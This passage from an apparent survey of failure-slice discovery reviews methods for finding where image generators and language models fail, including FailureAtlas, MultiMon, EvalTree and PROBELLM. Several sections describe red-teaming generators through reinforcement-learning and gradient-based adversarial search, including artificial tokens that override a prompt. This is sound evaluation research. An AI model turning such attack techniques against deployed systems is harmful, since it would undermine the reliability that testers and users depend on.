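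The pass mark is therefore more lenient on each attribute in longer prompts. If the entity is always right, a prompt with one attribute passes when that attribute is right in at least 60% of pictures. If the prompt has two attributes, and the entity and one attribute are always right, the other attribute has to be right in only 40%.

Chance also affects which entities the search flags. For an entity alone, each of the 25 pictures gives one answer, and the search flags the entity if 19 or fewer answers match. If the pictures are independent trials, the chance of a flag is as follows.

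| True success rate | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.75 | 62% |
| 0.80 | 38% |
| 0.85 | 16% |
| 0.90 | 3% |

An entity with a true rate of 0.85 should pass, but the search flags it about one time in six. Longer prompts give more answers, which reduces the noise somewhat, though answers about the same picture are not independent.

Chen and colleagues defend the choice of 25 pictures with a stability check on 100,000 prompts for each model. The average change in the success rate flattened out after about 15 pictures and was less than 0.6 percentage points beyond 25. But the check appears to measure how far each additional picture moves a running average, which shrinks regardless of the data. In a series of fair coin tosses, the 26th toss moves the share of heads by only about two points, while the standard error after 25 tosses is 10 points. A success rate of 0.85 has a standard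 error of about seven points after 25 pictures. This error hardly affects averages over thousands of prompts, but it affects the result for any single prompt.

The pruned part of the tree provides better evidence. Among 1,000 failures sampled from SDXL Turbo, more than 98% of the child prompts, which add one attribute, also failed. By comparison, 72% of SDXL Turbo's prompts with one attribute failed, and 37% of those with two. Pruning therefore loses little. The result also suggests that most of the failures are not due to chance, because a parent flagged by chance would often have children that pass. This is slightly surprising, because the score is an average over answers, so an easy attribute could lift a failing entity above the pass mark of 0.8. Most failures probably score well below that mark.

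However, the children contain their parent's words, so any mistake the judge makes about those words affects them too. To check the judge, Chen and colleagues generated five pictures for every entity and attribute and compared its answers with people's. The judge agreed with people on 96% of entities. For attributes, agreement was 84% according to the main text and 86% according to the appendix, only slightly above the pass mark of 0.8.

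That is less alarming than it looks, because the success rate also includes the answers about entities. If every disagreement comes from the judge rejecting a good picture, a perfect generator would score about 0.90 on prompts with one attribute. That still leaves little room for the generator's own mistakes. A generator that draws the entity every time and the attribute three times in four has a true score of 0.875, but would score about 0.80 with such a judge.

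The greater danger is an attribute that the judge assesses much less accurately than average. Agreement was lowest for temperature, hardness and visual density, which are difficult to see in a picture. If the judge accepts fewer than about 64% of good pictures for some attribute, even a perfect generator will usually miss the pass mark on prompts that add that attribute to an entity. An attribute appears in about 300 such prompts for SD1.5, so one that the judge cannot recognise could produce hundreds of false slices.

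A tester could remove most of the chance findings by generating 25 new pictures for each flagged prompt. An entity with a true rate of 0.85 would fail both the original test and the retest less than 3% of the time. To reduce the judge's mistakes, it would make sense to have people check each attribute on more than five pictures before the search begins, and to drop any the judge scores poorly.

### Are the failures due to scarce training data?

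Because the vocabulary is fixed, a tester can also count how often each term occurs in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues did this for SD1.5 with a random sample of a million items from LAION-2B, the collection of captioned web images it was trained on. The entities and attributes that SD1.5 drew badly were, on average, rarer than the others. The team attributes a slice's failures to scarcity if its frequency is below some fraction α of its layer's average, and a substantial share of the failing entities met this condition.

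The comparison of averages is stronger evidence than the second test, because a few very common entities, such as people, can pull an average far above the typical entity. Many entities that SD1.5 draws well may therefore also count as "scarce" by that test. Scarcity doesn't explain every failure, since SD1.5 also fails on "badminton" and "sensor", which are relatively frequent in the data. Badminton may be hard to draw because of its thin racket strings and small shuttlecock. The evidence is a correlation, and Chen and colleagues say that adding data may not fully resolve a failure. Testing whether scarcity causes failures would require training the model on more pictures of one rare entity and checking whether that entity improves more than other rare ones.

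### One search for classifiers, summarisers and generators

FailureAtlas was designed for image generators. Sagar and colleagues tested more directly what carries over, because they applied one search method to three kinds of model. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Their program starts from an input (the state), alters it (the action) and receives a higher reward the worse the model does.

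| | Image classifiers | Text summarisers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | A photo from ImageNet | A text, as an embedding | One of 21 prompt templates |
| Actions | 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and saturation | 16 edits, such as misspelling or deleting a word | 27 combinations of a personal attribute, a profession and a place |
| Reward | Rises with the classifier's confidence in a wrong label | Low word overlap with a human summary, multiplied by length | People's ratings of bias and quality, or the distance between prompt and picture according to CLIP |

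For example, one template describes a person "brainstorming new ideas", and the program might fill in "unique", "scientist" and "corporate office". The search algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates the total reward each action will bring in each state. It chooses actions at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate.

Sagar and colleagues report that DQN found more failures than random search on every model: 499 against 33 for the classifier AlexNet, 109 against 35 for the summariser BART, and 85 against 31 for Stable Diffusion. These seem unlikely to be total counts. AlexNet mislabels over 40% of unaltered photos, so a random search should find 33 errors within about 80 photos, but the team timed its searches over 1,000 steps. The figures may instead be the number of failures for the most frequent action, since the follow-up paper labels a similar figure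 "max count".

If so, the numbers mainly show that DQN concentrates on a few actions. The entropy figures in the same comparison, which measure how evenly a search spreads its choices, support this. On Stable Diffusion, random search had an entropy of 4.32 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among 20 of the 27 combinations, while DQN had 3.65 bits, equivalent to about 13. The paper treats lower entropy as a sign of certainty, but for a method meant to map a model's failures, it could just as well mean that the search missed some of them.

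The follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), suggests that the gaps are real. It compared DQN with two other algorithms, PPO and A2C, on the same generator. GPT-4o wrote the prompt templates and scored how badly each picture matched its prompt. PPO and A2C learn a probability for every action and sample from those probabilities, so they keep trying alternatives. DQN chose its most frequent combination 812 times, against 26 for PPO and 47 for A2C. Yet PPO and A2C collected over 20% more total reward, so the failure DQN kept returning to did not earn an especially high reward. The three algorithms also differed in which combination they ranked as the worst. Sagar and colleagues recommend PPO or A2C for finding many kinds of failure and consider DQN suitable for finding a single one quickly.

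The classifier and the generator shared a learning algorithm, but the states, actions and rewards all had to be replaced, and these determine which failures the search can find. The classifier's reward comes from a label, and the summariser's comes from BLEU, a word-overlap score that can be low even for a good summary. For the generator, the human reward is a bias rating multiplied by a quality rating, both with 10 as the highest score. This favours well-drawn biased pictures, although the stated aim was to find the worst quality as well as the most bias.

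One part of the method, analysing the neighbourhood of a failure, didn't transfer. For classifiers, Sagar and colleagues measured how fine-tuning affected combinations at different distances from a failure. Distance is meaningful there because a photo rotated by 10 degrees is close to the same photo rotated by 15. They note that this analysis does not work for language models and image generators, whose actions have no such order. For example, the search has no useful way to rank "scientist" and "professor" by their distance from "artist".

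The image test also probably did not need reinforcement learning. Its 27 combinations and 21 templates give only 567 prompts, so generating 25 pictures for each would take 14,175 pictures, far fewer than the roughly 11 million FailureAtlas needed for SD1.5. A learned search should have a clearer advantage when there are too many combinations to test in full.

The team then tried to repair the failures they had found. They used DALL·E 3 to generate equal numbers of pictures of men and women for the worst combination, an artist in a research centre, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them by training a small set of added weights. The ratio of men to women in its pictures fell from 1.65 to 1.16, or from 62% men to 54%. Pictures in which people could not tell the person's gender became 43% less common. After fine-tuning, the worst combination was a scientist in a corporate office.

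Some combination will always be the worst, so which one it is matters less than how badly the model fails on it. On the classifiers, the new failure peaks after repair were lower than the old ones. Sagar and colleagues acknowledge that reducing one failure may increase another, and suggest repeating the search after every repair.

### Starting from sentences that an encoder confuses

All of these searches have to generate pictures before they can find failures. Tong and colleagues avoid this with MultiMon, which uses the fact that many image generators first pass the prompt through CLIP's text encoder. MultiMon looks for prompts with different meanings that the encoder represents almost identically. If "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" are such a pair, the generator can hardly draw them differently, and at least one of the two pictures is likely to be wrong. This reverses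 the metamorphic test in *MetaLogic*, which looks for prompts with the same meaning that produce different pictures.

The method compares every pair of sentences in a large collection. From the pairs whose embeddings clearly differ under a second text encoder, it keeps the 150 with the most similar CLIP embeddings. GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs and writes new pairs for each pattern. The method found 14 patterns, including negation, quantities, spatial relations and differences in time. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs also had nearly identical CLIP embeddings.

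When Tong and colleagues prompted GPT-4 for patterns without showing it any pairs, it listed only two of the 14, and far fewer of the new pairs worked. This suggests that most of the weaknesses did not come from its training data alone. The weaknesses found also depend on the choice of sentences. The problem with time turned up in only one of the two collections, and the problem with numbers only in the other.

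Two of the researchers labelled pictures from four generators without knowing where each pair had come from. At least one of the two pictures was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs, compared with 20% when GPT-4 had started from random pairs. Because one wrong picture was enough for a pair to count, as few as 40% of MultiMon's pictures could have been wrong. The difference from the baseline is still large, and people judged the pictures, so the doubts about judge models don't apply.

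MultiMon comes closest to Domino's original aim, because it turns unsorted errors into a short list that a person can read. But it can only find failures that arise in the text encoder. If the encoder separates "few" from "many" but the rest of the generator doesn't use the difference, MultiMon will miss the failure. Its findings apply to another generator only if that generator uses the same encoder or one with the same weaknesses.

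### Searching the prompt and the starting noise

An image generator takes random starting noise as well as a prompt, but FailureAtlas and MultiMon do not search over the noise. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) searches both inputs with a method called SAGE. SAGE adapts adversarial attacks on classifiers, which follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the model's error.

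SAGE starts with the prompt "A photo of a cat" and uses a set of image classifiers to estimate whether the generated picture contains a cat. A language model proposes next words for the prompt. SAGE computes which embedding in that position would most lower the estimate, adds the proposed word closest to it, and repeats this up to ten times. Because the words come from a language model, the prompt stays readable, whereas earlier attacks often produced gibberish.

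SAGE looks for a small change to the starting noise that removes the cat from the image while the prompt stays the same. The gradient shrinks as it passes back through the many steps of image generation, so Liu and colleagues add a shortcut from the starting noise to a later step. They remove the shortcut before generating the final image.

SAGE's search is rewarded whenever the classifiers miss the cat, so it also finds pictures of cats that the classifiers fail to recognise. In a test of 40 searches, only 32.5% of the apparent failures were real. Adding a classifier trained on outlines alone, which is harder to fool with unusual textures and styles, raised the share to 77.5%. The search steers towards the judge's mistakes, whereas FailureAtlas tests prompts in bulk and encounters such mistakes only at their usual rate. A judge that is good enough for a benchmark may therefore not be good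 enough for a search like SAGE's.

In the main experiment, people checked the results for 20 common objects. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, 80.7% of SAGE's searches over noise found a real failure, compared with 12.5% for a standard attack. The classifiers had marked all of SAGE's noise searches as successes, so they were wrong about roughly a fifth of them. For prompts, 59.8% of SAGE's searches succeeded, compared with 6.4% for a simpler search. A prompt search counted as a success if more than 10 of 100 pictures were wrong, which is a lower threshold than FailureAtlas's. On average, though, the prompts that met it produced wrong pictures 67.5% of the time.

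Some of the prompts are surprisingly simple. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually works, but with "fighting" in place of "and", 97% of the pictures have no cat. This may be partly because "fighting fish" is also the name of a fish. A clearer example is "a photo of a cat tracking bears", for which 96% of the pictures have no cat. SAGE finds individual failures, but people still have to group them into slices. Liu and colleagues sorted the prompts by hand into ten kinds, including actions, numbers, viewpoints and parts of objects.

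The noise failures do not fit the usual idea of a slice. Some starting noise gives a distorted cat, and some gives a natural-looking background with no cat. The distorted pictures are systematic, because they come from connected regions of the noise, but no phrase describes what those inputs have in common. Most of the noise that SAGE found looked statistically ordinary, so users could get similar noise by chance. With random noise and the plain prompt, five objects that the search had identified as fragile were missing from 2.7% of pictures on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on GLIDE, an older model. This may partly explain why some seeds do much better than others.

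SAGE also found artificial tokens that override the rest of the prompt. For example, adding one such token to "a photo of a cat" always produces a car. Users can't type these tokens because they aren't words, so this finding matters less for ordinary use. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so outsiders can't run it on a generator available only through a company's website.

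### Comparing generated pictures with training pictures

FailureAtlas and SAGE can find that something is missing from an image only if the prompt names it. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, look for missing things without naming them first. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, gave each caption to four generators, and compared what appears in the real pictures with what appears in the generated ones.

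To do this, they needed a list of visual concepts. They passed the pictures through DINOv2, a model that turns a picture into an embedding without using text. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, then rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few items from a learned list of 32,000. Many items on the list correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a palm tree or a wooden background. If $\xi_k(x)$ is the strength of concept *k* in picture *x*, the score for that concept is

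$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x_{\text{generated}})]-\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x_{\text{real}})]\big)$$

where σ squeezes the difference between the two averages into the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 means that the concept is equally strong in both sets. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if it scores below 0.1 and exaggerated if it scores above 0.9.

Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents. Wooden backgrounds, palm trees and the shadows under animals were exaggerated. A tester writing prompts would be unlikely to think to ask for white space, so this method can find slices that nobody named in advance. The search doesn't need a judge model, but somebody has to look at the pictures for each concept and decide what it is, as with any cluster of photos.

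Some blind spots appeared in only one model. Kandinsky, for example, left out pans that the other three drew. Across all 32,000 concepts, Stable Diffusion 1.5's scores correlated at 0.82 with those of version 2.1, but at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. A list of weaknesses for one family of generators is therefore a poor guide to another, even though all four models were trained on LAION data.

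A generator can suppress a concept and still draw what people specified, because web captions often leave out much of what a picture shows. If a photo shows a garden with a bird feeder but the caption mentions only the garden, a generator that draws the garden without a feeder has followed the caption. Bohacek and colleagues recognise that vague captions explain some of the differences, but in other cases the caption clearly named the missing concept.

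They also found larger differences for concepts that are rare in the real pictures, which fits the link FailureAtlas found between failures and scarce data. But a concept that occurs in one picture in 5,000 would appear only about twice in this sample, so some differences could be noise. The two methods would work well together. A tester could take a concept that looks suppressed, write a prompt that asks for it explicitly, and generate 25 pictures. If the bird feeder appears in nearly all of them, the captions caused the apparent suppression.

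## Does slice discovery work on language models?

A prompt for an image generator lists what the picture should contain, so two prompts that share words usually share requirements. This is less true of prompts for a language model. "A robin lays five eggs in each of three nests, and a cat eats four. How many are left?" mentions birds, but a model that gets it wrong probably has trouble with arithmetic. Anyone looking for error slices in a language model therefore has to decide what makes two prompts similar.

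### Tests that people plan in advance

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, left this decision to people. Their method, CheckList, is a grid for planning tests. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, the order of events, and who did what to whom. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses many simple inputs with known answers. For example, a sentiment classifier should not label "The food is not poor" as negative.
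- An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the name of a city, and expects the same output.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a message about an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

The last two are metamorphic tests, so they need no labels. Testers write sentences with blanks and fill them from word lists, which turns one idea into hundreds of inputs.

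Google's commercial sentiment classifier misclassified 54% of simple negations like the one about the food, and Amazon's misclassified 29%. BERT, an open model, was right on 91.5% of ordinary test sentences that contained a negation, but it failed on 85% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

The grid also helps people think of tests. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 participants two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found 2.2 serious bugs on average, those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, the difference between 5.5 and 6.2 could easily be chance.

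All three tasks in the paper had answers that a program could check: a sentiment, a yes or no on whether two questions match, and a short answer taken from a passage. For free text, minimum functionality tests still work if the prompt has a checkable answer. For invariance tests, the tester has to name a property that should stay the same. If a user asks for a story set in Paris and then for one set in Lima, the stories should differ, but the language, for example, should not. Directional tests work when the effect is measurable, such as a lower word count when the user asks for a shorter summary.

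Ribeiro and colleagues counted an invariance failure only if the prediction changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, which filters out trivial changes. A free-text answer has no comparable single probability, so a tester would have to compare success rates instead.

### Asking an annotator which errors belong together

CheckList finds only weaknesses that somebody thought to test. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) starts from an observed error instead. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 answered Montreal, perhaps because it associates cold cities with the north. It also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris goes south. A method could start from the first error, look for similar cases like the second, and ask an annotator whether the two errors belong together.

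Their experiment used a different task, however, which was classifying online comments as toxic or not. The method runs each comment through Llama 3.1 8B and takes either the raw activations from the model's next-to-last layer or features from a sparse autoencoder. It then trains a small classifier on a few annotated examples to recognise members of a slice. The method repeatedly picks the comment for which the classifier's prediction is least certain, obtains the correct label, and retrains the classifier, until the labelling budget runs out.

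Across several slices, Zhang and colleagues report competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the slice labels. For a slice based on readers' "disagree" reactions, the best version reached 85.8% accuracy with 250 of 12,504 labels (2%), while a simpler classifier with sparse autoencoder features reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels (about 8%). Choosing uncertain comments to label worked better than choosing random or varied ones. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them share vocabulary. Some reaction-based slices barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

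These accuracies are hard to interpret without the size of each slice. If 15% of comments belonged to a slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would be 85% accurate. A more basic limitation is that the language model only supplies features for sorting comments that already have labels. It generates no text, so this is slice discovery for a classifier again, and the question about London and Montreal remains an illustration.

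### What makes two prompts similar?

Suppose three language models answer six prompts, with these invented results:

| Prompt | Topic | Skill | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How many of the robin's eggs are left? | Birds | Arithmetic | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2. Which living bird has the largest wingspan? | Birds | Recall | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3. Describe a robin in exactly twelve words. | Birds | Exact length | Fail | Pass | Fail |
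| 4. How far is the train from its starting point? | Trains | Arithmetic | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 5. When did the Stockton and Darlington Railway open? | Trains | Recall | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 6. Describe a steam train in exactly twelve words. | Trains | Exact length | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Grouping by topic is misleading here. Model A fails one in three prompts on each topic, so it appears to have no particular weakness. Model B fails one bird prompt and two train prompts, which suggests a problem with trains.

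Grouping the prompts by skill shows a developer what to work on. Model A fails both prompts that demand an exact length and passes all the others, while Model B fails both arithmetic prompts and one of the two recall prompts.

Grouping by pattern of failure puts prompts 3 and 6 together, because A and C fail them and B does not. Prompts 1, 4 and 5 form a second group, because only B fails them. The second group mixes arithmetic with a date and has no obvious name, but the grouping helps with prediction. If A fails a new prompt, C will probably fail it too.

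Six prompts are far too few to diagnose a weakness. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) counts a slice as weak only if the model fails repeatedly on prompts with a similar structure, which may come from different benchmarks.

Many tools end up grouping prompts by topic because they cluster ordinary text embeddings, which mostly reflect topic. *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that this also groups easy prompts with hard ones. "Write a romantic story" and "write a romantic adventure story" have similar embeddings, but fewer stories satisfy the second. If a model does badly on the second, the group's average score falls, and a developer may wrongly conclude that the model can't write romantic stories.

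Their solution is to represent each prompt as a box instead of a point. A general prompt gets a large box, and a more specific version gets a smaller box inside it. The method measures how far prompt *a* is a special case of prompt *b* by the share of *a*'s box that lies inside *b*'s:

$$p(b\mid a)=\frac{\text{Vol}(a\cap b)}{\text{Vol}(a)}$$

On responses from 17 language models, this found 13.5% more weaknesses than ordinary embeddings did.

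In another of their tests, similarity between prompts predicted performance only weakly. They predicted a response's quality score by averaging the scores for the five most similar prompts. The typical error was 1.83 points for a random baseline, 1.56 for the best ordinary embedding and 1.53 for the main version of the boxes. Both kinds of similarity help, but they leave most of the variation in quality unexplained.

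### A tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups questions by skill. A language model reads each question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill required, leaving out the specifics. For prompts 1 and 4, it might write "solving word problems in several steps" both times. The method embeds these phrases instead of the questions, so the robin and the train no longer affect the grouping. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into two to ten groups, then keeps dividing each group until only single questions remain. Finally, a language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups within it.

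The tester sets an accuracy threshold and counts a branch as weak if a binomial test finds that the model's accuracy on it is significantly below that threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a branch with 9 right answers out of 20 does not count as weak, because a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score that low or lower about 13% of the time. A branch with 45 right out of 100 does count, because such a model would score that low or lower only about 0.2% of the time.

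The method reports a weak branch only if all its direct sub-branches with at least 20 questions are also weak. Otherwise it searches further down. If a model does badly on algebra overall but handles the four basic operations well, the method should report abstract algebra instead of algebra.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% of those that required trigonometry to analyse shapes. Zeng and colleagues used 4,000 MATH questions to find weaknesses and another 1,000 to test them. Models did worse on the weaknesses found by their method, EvalTree, than on those found by two other methods, TextDiff and QualEval. TextDiff has a language model describe how failed questions differ from solved ones, and QualEval sorts questions into a flat list of skills.

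EvalTree builds its tree without using the tested model's errors, so it avoids the problem in the earlier bird feeder example. It can still flag branches by chance, because it tests many of them and doesn't correct for the number of tests. Zeng and colleagues leave users to compensate by setting a stricter threshold.

The method also works on prompts without a right answer, if a judge model compares two models' responses. Zeng and colleagues did this with 10,000 instructions from real users, showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders. A weakness is then a kind of request on which one model tends to lose to the other, though both may still do badly on other kinds of request.

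Sometimes a model does poorly on a slice because of how its responses are judged. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a branch about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. The low ranking was real, but it reflected a disagreement between voters and developers about what makes a good response.

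### Grouping tasks by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them. It uses results from 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of maths, science, general knowledge, code and instruction-following. It clusters tasks by the similarity of their pass/fail results across the models, weighted 0.9, and of their wording, weighted 0.1. A language model then names each cluster from five examples.

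Saban kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed, and asked three research questions.

To test whether the clusters make sense, Saban compared them with clusters based on wording alone, on failures alone, on the source benchmark and on random assignment. The combined method produced 25 clusters and left 3% of tasks unassigned, compared with 45% for wording alone. It also drew on at least two benchmarks in 87% of its clusters, compared with 40% for wording alone.

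However, the clusters are not well separated. Their silhouette score was 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means items are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. Saban shuffled each model's results 1,000 times and never got a score as high as the real one. But this test kept the clusters fitted to the real data, so the shuffled data was almost bound to score lower. A fairer test would recluster each shuffled dataset.

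Coherence was also mixed. In an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged that only 54.7% of sampled tasks matched their cluster's name, though the share was 93.3% for arithmetic clusters.

Saban tested whether the clusters could reduce the amount of testing a model needs. He left out one model at a time, built the clusters from the other 17, and used only a few of the missing model's results to try to rank the clusters by how badly it did on them. The score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated ranking matches the true one and about 0 if they are unrelated.

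| How tasks were chosen | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some from each cluster | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Some from each benchmark | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| At random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

Sampling by cluster did best with 50 tasks but no longer led at 100. It also has a built-in advantage, because the test is to rank those same clusters.

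**Can other models' failures predict a new model's?** For each cluster, Saban used the other models' results to predict whether the held-out model would fail more than half of the tasks. A majority vote of the other models had a 74% chance of ranking a failed cluster above a passed one. Copying the most similar model raised this to 88%, and combining the five most similar models gave 84%. The five-model method scored 95–100% for the six models that Saban tested directly, but was no better than chance (51%) for one older model, Yi-34B.

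The data cast doubt on all three answers. By Saban's scoring, at least one of the four recent models failed 91% of the questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and 98% of those from MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Such high failure rates on these old benchmarks are implausible for models like GPT-5.4. In a cluster of tasks about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96%, while the much older Llama 3 70B failed 7%. Saban scored the newer models directly but took the results for 12 older ones from a public leaderboard, so a fault in the scoring seems more likely than a real gap. If the same fault affected all the newer models, it would also make their results easy to predict from one another.

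Missing data adds to the problem. The leaderboard covered only three of the six benchmarks, and 55% of the table's entries were missing. Saban filled each gap with the model's average, so 12 of the 18 entries for a coding task are averages that contain no information about that task.

Grouping by pattern of failure may be most useful for finding faults like these. Saban also applied the method to 363 longer conversations with five models. In one cluster of 21 conversations, GPT-5.4 failed almost every time and the other four models never did, a difference Saban attributes to the test software. When a strong model fails a cluster that weaker models pass, the scoring is worth checking first.

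### Writing new questions where a model fails

EvalTree and FailureScope can find a weakness only if an existing benchmark covers it. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new questions, starting from the items in five benchmarks that a model got wrong. A language model writes each new question in one of two ways. In a broad search, it looks at a sample of the questions so far and writes one on a different topic. In a local search, it makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a number, to see whether the failure recurs.

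To decide which question to build on next, the search scores each candidate *v* that came from an earlier question *u*:

$$\hat p(v)+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here *p̂*(*v*) is the share of new questions based on *v* that the model failed, *N* is the number of times the search has built on a question, and β sets the weight given to exploration. Suppose β is 0.5 and the search has built on *u* 12 times. A candidate with 6 failures in 10 attempts scores 0.85, and one with 1 failure in 2 attempts scores 1.06. The search picks the second because its failure rate is less certain after only two attempts.

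The question writer can run Python and search the web to work out a reference answer, and GPT-5.2 compares the tested model's response with it. In a human check, 93.6% of the reference answers were correct, and GPT-5.2's verdicts always matched people's. If 6.4% of reference answers are wrong in general, they could account for up to 18% of the failures of a model with a 36% error rate. The search is also rewarded for finding these false failures, as with SAGE on image generators.

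Huang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 questions for each of the five benchmarks. Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20b on questions derived from SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on questions derived from MBPP. Llama's error rate averaged 80%, compared with 50% on questions from an earlier method, AutoDetect. These figures show how well the search finds hard questions, but they are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use.

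To sort the failures, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each response, and the method embeds this description together with the question. A clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups and leaves the rest unassigned (32–51% of failures in the five models reported). To name each group, a language model reads typical failures, failures at the group's edge, and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers help show where a weakness ends. Domino does not use this comparison in its descriptions.

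### More kinds of failure, or just more failures?

Across the 12 models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate, with a correlation of 0.864. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher error rates fail in more diverse ways. But every model answered the same number of questions, so a higher error rate also gives the algorithm more failures to cluster. For four of the models, the published figures allow a rough check:

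| Model | Failures out of 500 | Clusters | Clusters per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 209 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 293 | 11 | 3.8 |
| Ministral 14B | 325 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 400 | 19 | 4.8 |

Llama had nearly twice as many failures as DeepSeek and nearly twice as many clusters, so its failures were no more varied in proportion to their number. But clusters don't always increase with failures. In a separate comparison, a 2023 Mistral model with an error rate of 81% and a 2025 one with 57% both had 16 clusters. The correlation therefore doesn't settle whether a model has more clusters simply because it has more failures. A better test would draw the same number of failures from each model, cluster each sample, and compare the number of clusters.

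Llama's failures on the existing benchmarks formed 4 clusters and its failures on the new questions formed 19, and each set of clusters happened to have about 240 members in total. Because the totals are similar, this comparison is better evidence that the search finds more distinct groups than a fixed benchmark does. However, the local search writes many near-copies of the same question, and each batch of copies could form its own cluster.

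### Slices of an agent's work

Huang and colleagues restrict their method to questions with a definite answer. Code repair is more open, because many different changes can fix the same bug, though a program can test each one. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) studied an agent (a language model that can run commands) on 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. They grouped the tasks by how the agent worked. Their measurements include how much it moved between stages such as reading, editing and testing, and how many of the files in the human fix it also edited.

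An evolutionary search then forms slices whose members have similar measurements and mostly the same result, either success or failure. These slices were much more consistent than those from a mixture model or HDBSCAN, which is expected because the search optimises for consistency. They were also about as coherent or more so. But these slices describe the agent's behaviour instead of the bugs, so a developer can't use them to identify difficult new bug reports until the agent has worked on those reports.

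Muse and colleagues use the slices to find what gets worse when a developer changes the system. Replacing one language model with another raised the share of solved bugs from 56.4% to 63.4%, but the failure rate rose in 13 of the 52 slices. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because a slice has at most 20 tasks and one extra failure can make it count as worse. Running the unchanged agent twice would show how many slices get worse by chance.

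## How are errors in generated text annotated and classified?

A slice such as "questions that need trigonometry" shows where a model fails but not what is wrong with its answers. Somebody has to read the answers and mark the errors to find that out. TIDE can classify object detectors' errors automatically, but text can go wrong in far more ways, so annotators need rules for which errors to mark and how to label them.

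### Two schemes, one paragraph

Suppose a survey of garden nests has the following record. The robins laid five eggs, four chicks left the nest on 10 May, and a cat took the fifth. The blue tits laid nine eggs, and eight chicks left on 20 May. Someone asks a model to summarise the robins' season, including any losses, and it writes:

> The robins laid nine eggs. Four chicks left the nest on 10 May, so more than half of the brood survived. The nest was then empty, with no birds left in it.

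In the crudest form of annotation, annotators judge each answer as a whole, so a developer learns only whether it failed. In span annotation, they mark the exact words that are wrong.

*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes a scheme for annotating errors in texts generated from data, such as reports on basketball games. Annotators check each statement against the facts. For each error, they suggest a correction and choose one of six categories: wrong number, wrong name, other wrong word, context error (a phrase that misleads because of the text around it), not checkable, and other.

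Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, designed a scheme called Scarecrow for free-form text that has no record behind it. Readers choose from ten types:

- **Language errors:** grammar and usage, off-prompt, redundant, self-contradiction, incoherent
- **Factual errors:** bad math, encyclopedic (a fact the reader knows to be wrong), commonsense
- **Reader issues:** technical jargon, and "needs Google", for claims the reader would have to look up

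Applied to the robin paragraph, the two schemes would probably give these results:

| Words | Six accuracy categories | Scarecrow |
|---|---|---|
| "nine" | Wrong number | Needs Google, if anything |
| "more than half" | No error (four of five survived) | Bad math (four of nine is less than half) |
| "with no birds left in it" | No error | Redundant |
| The missing cat | Nothing to mark | Nothing to mark |

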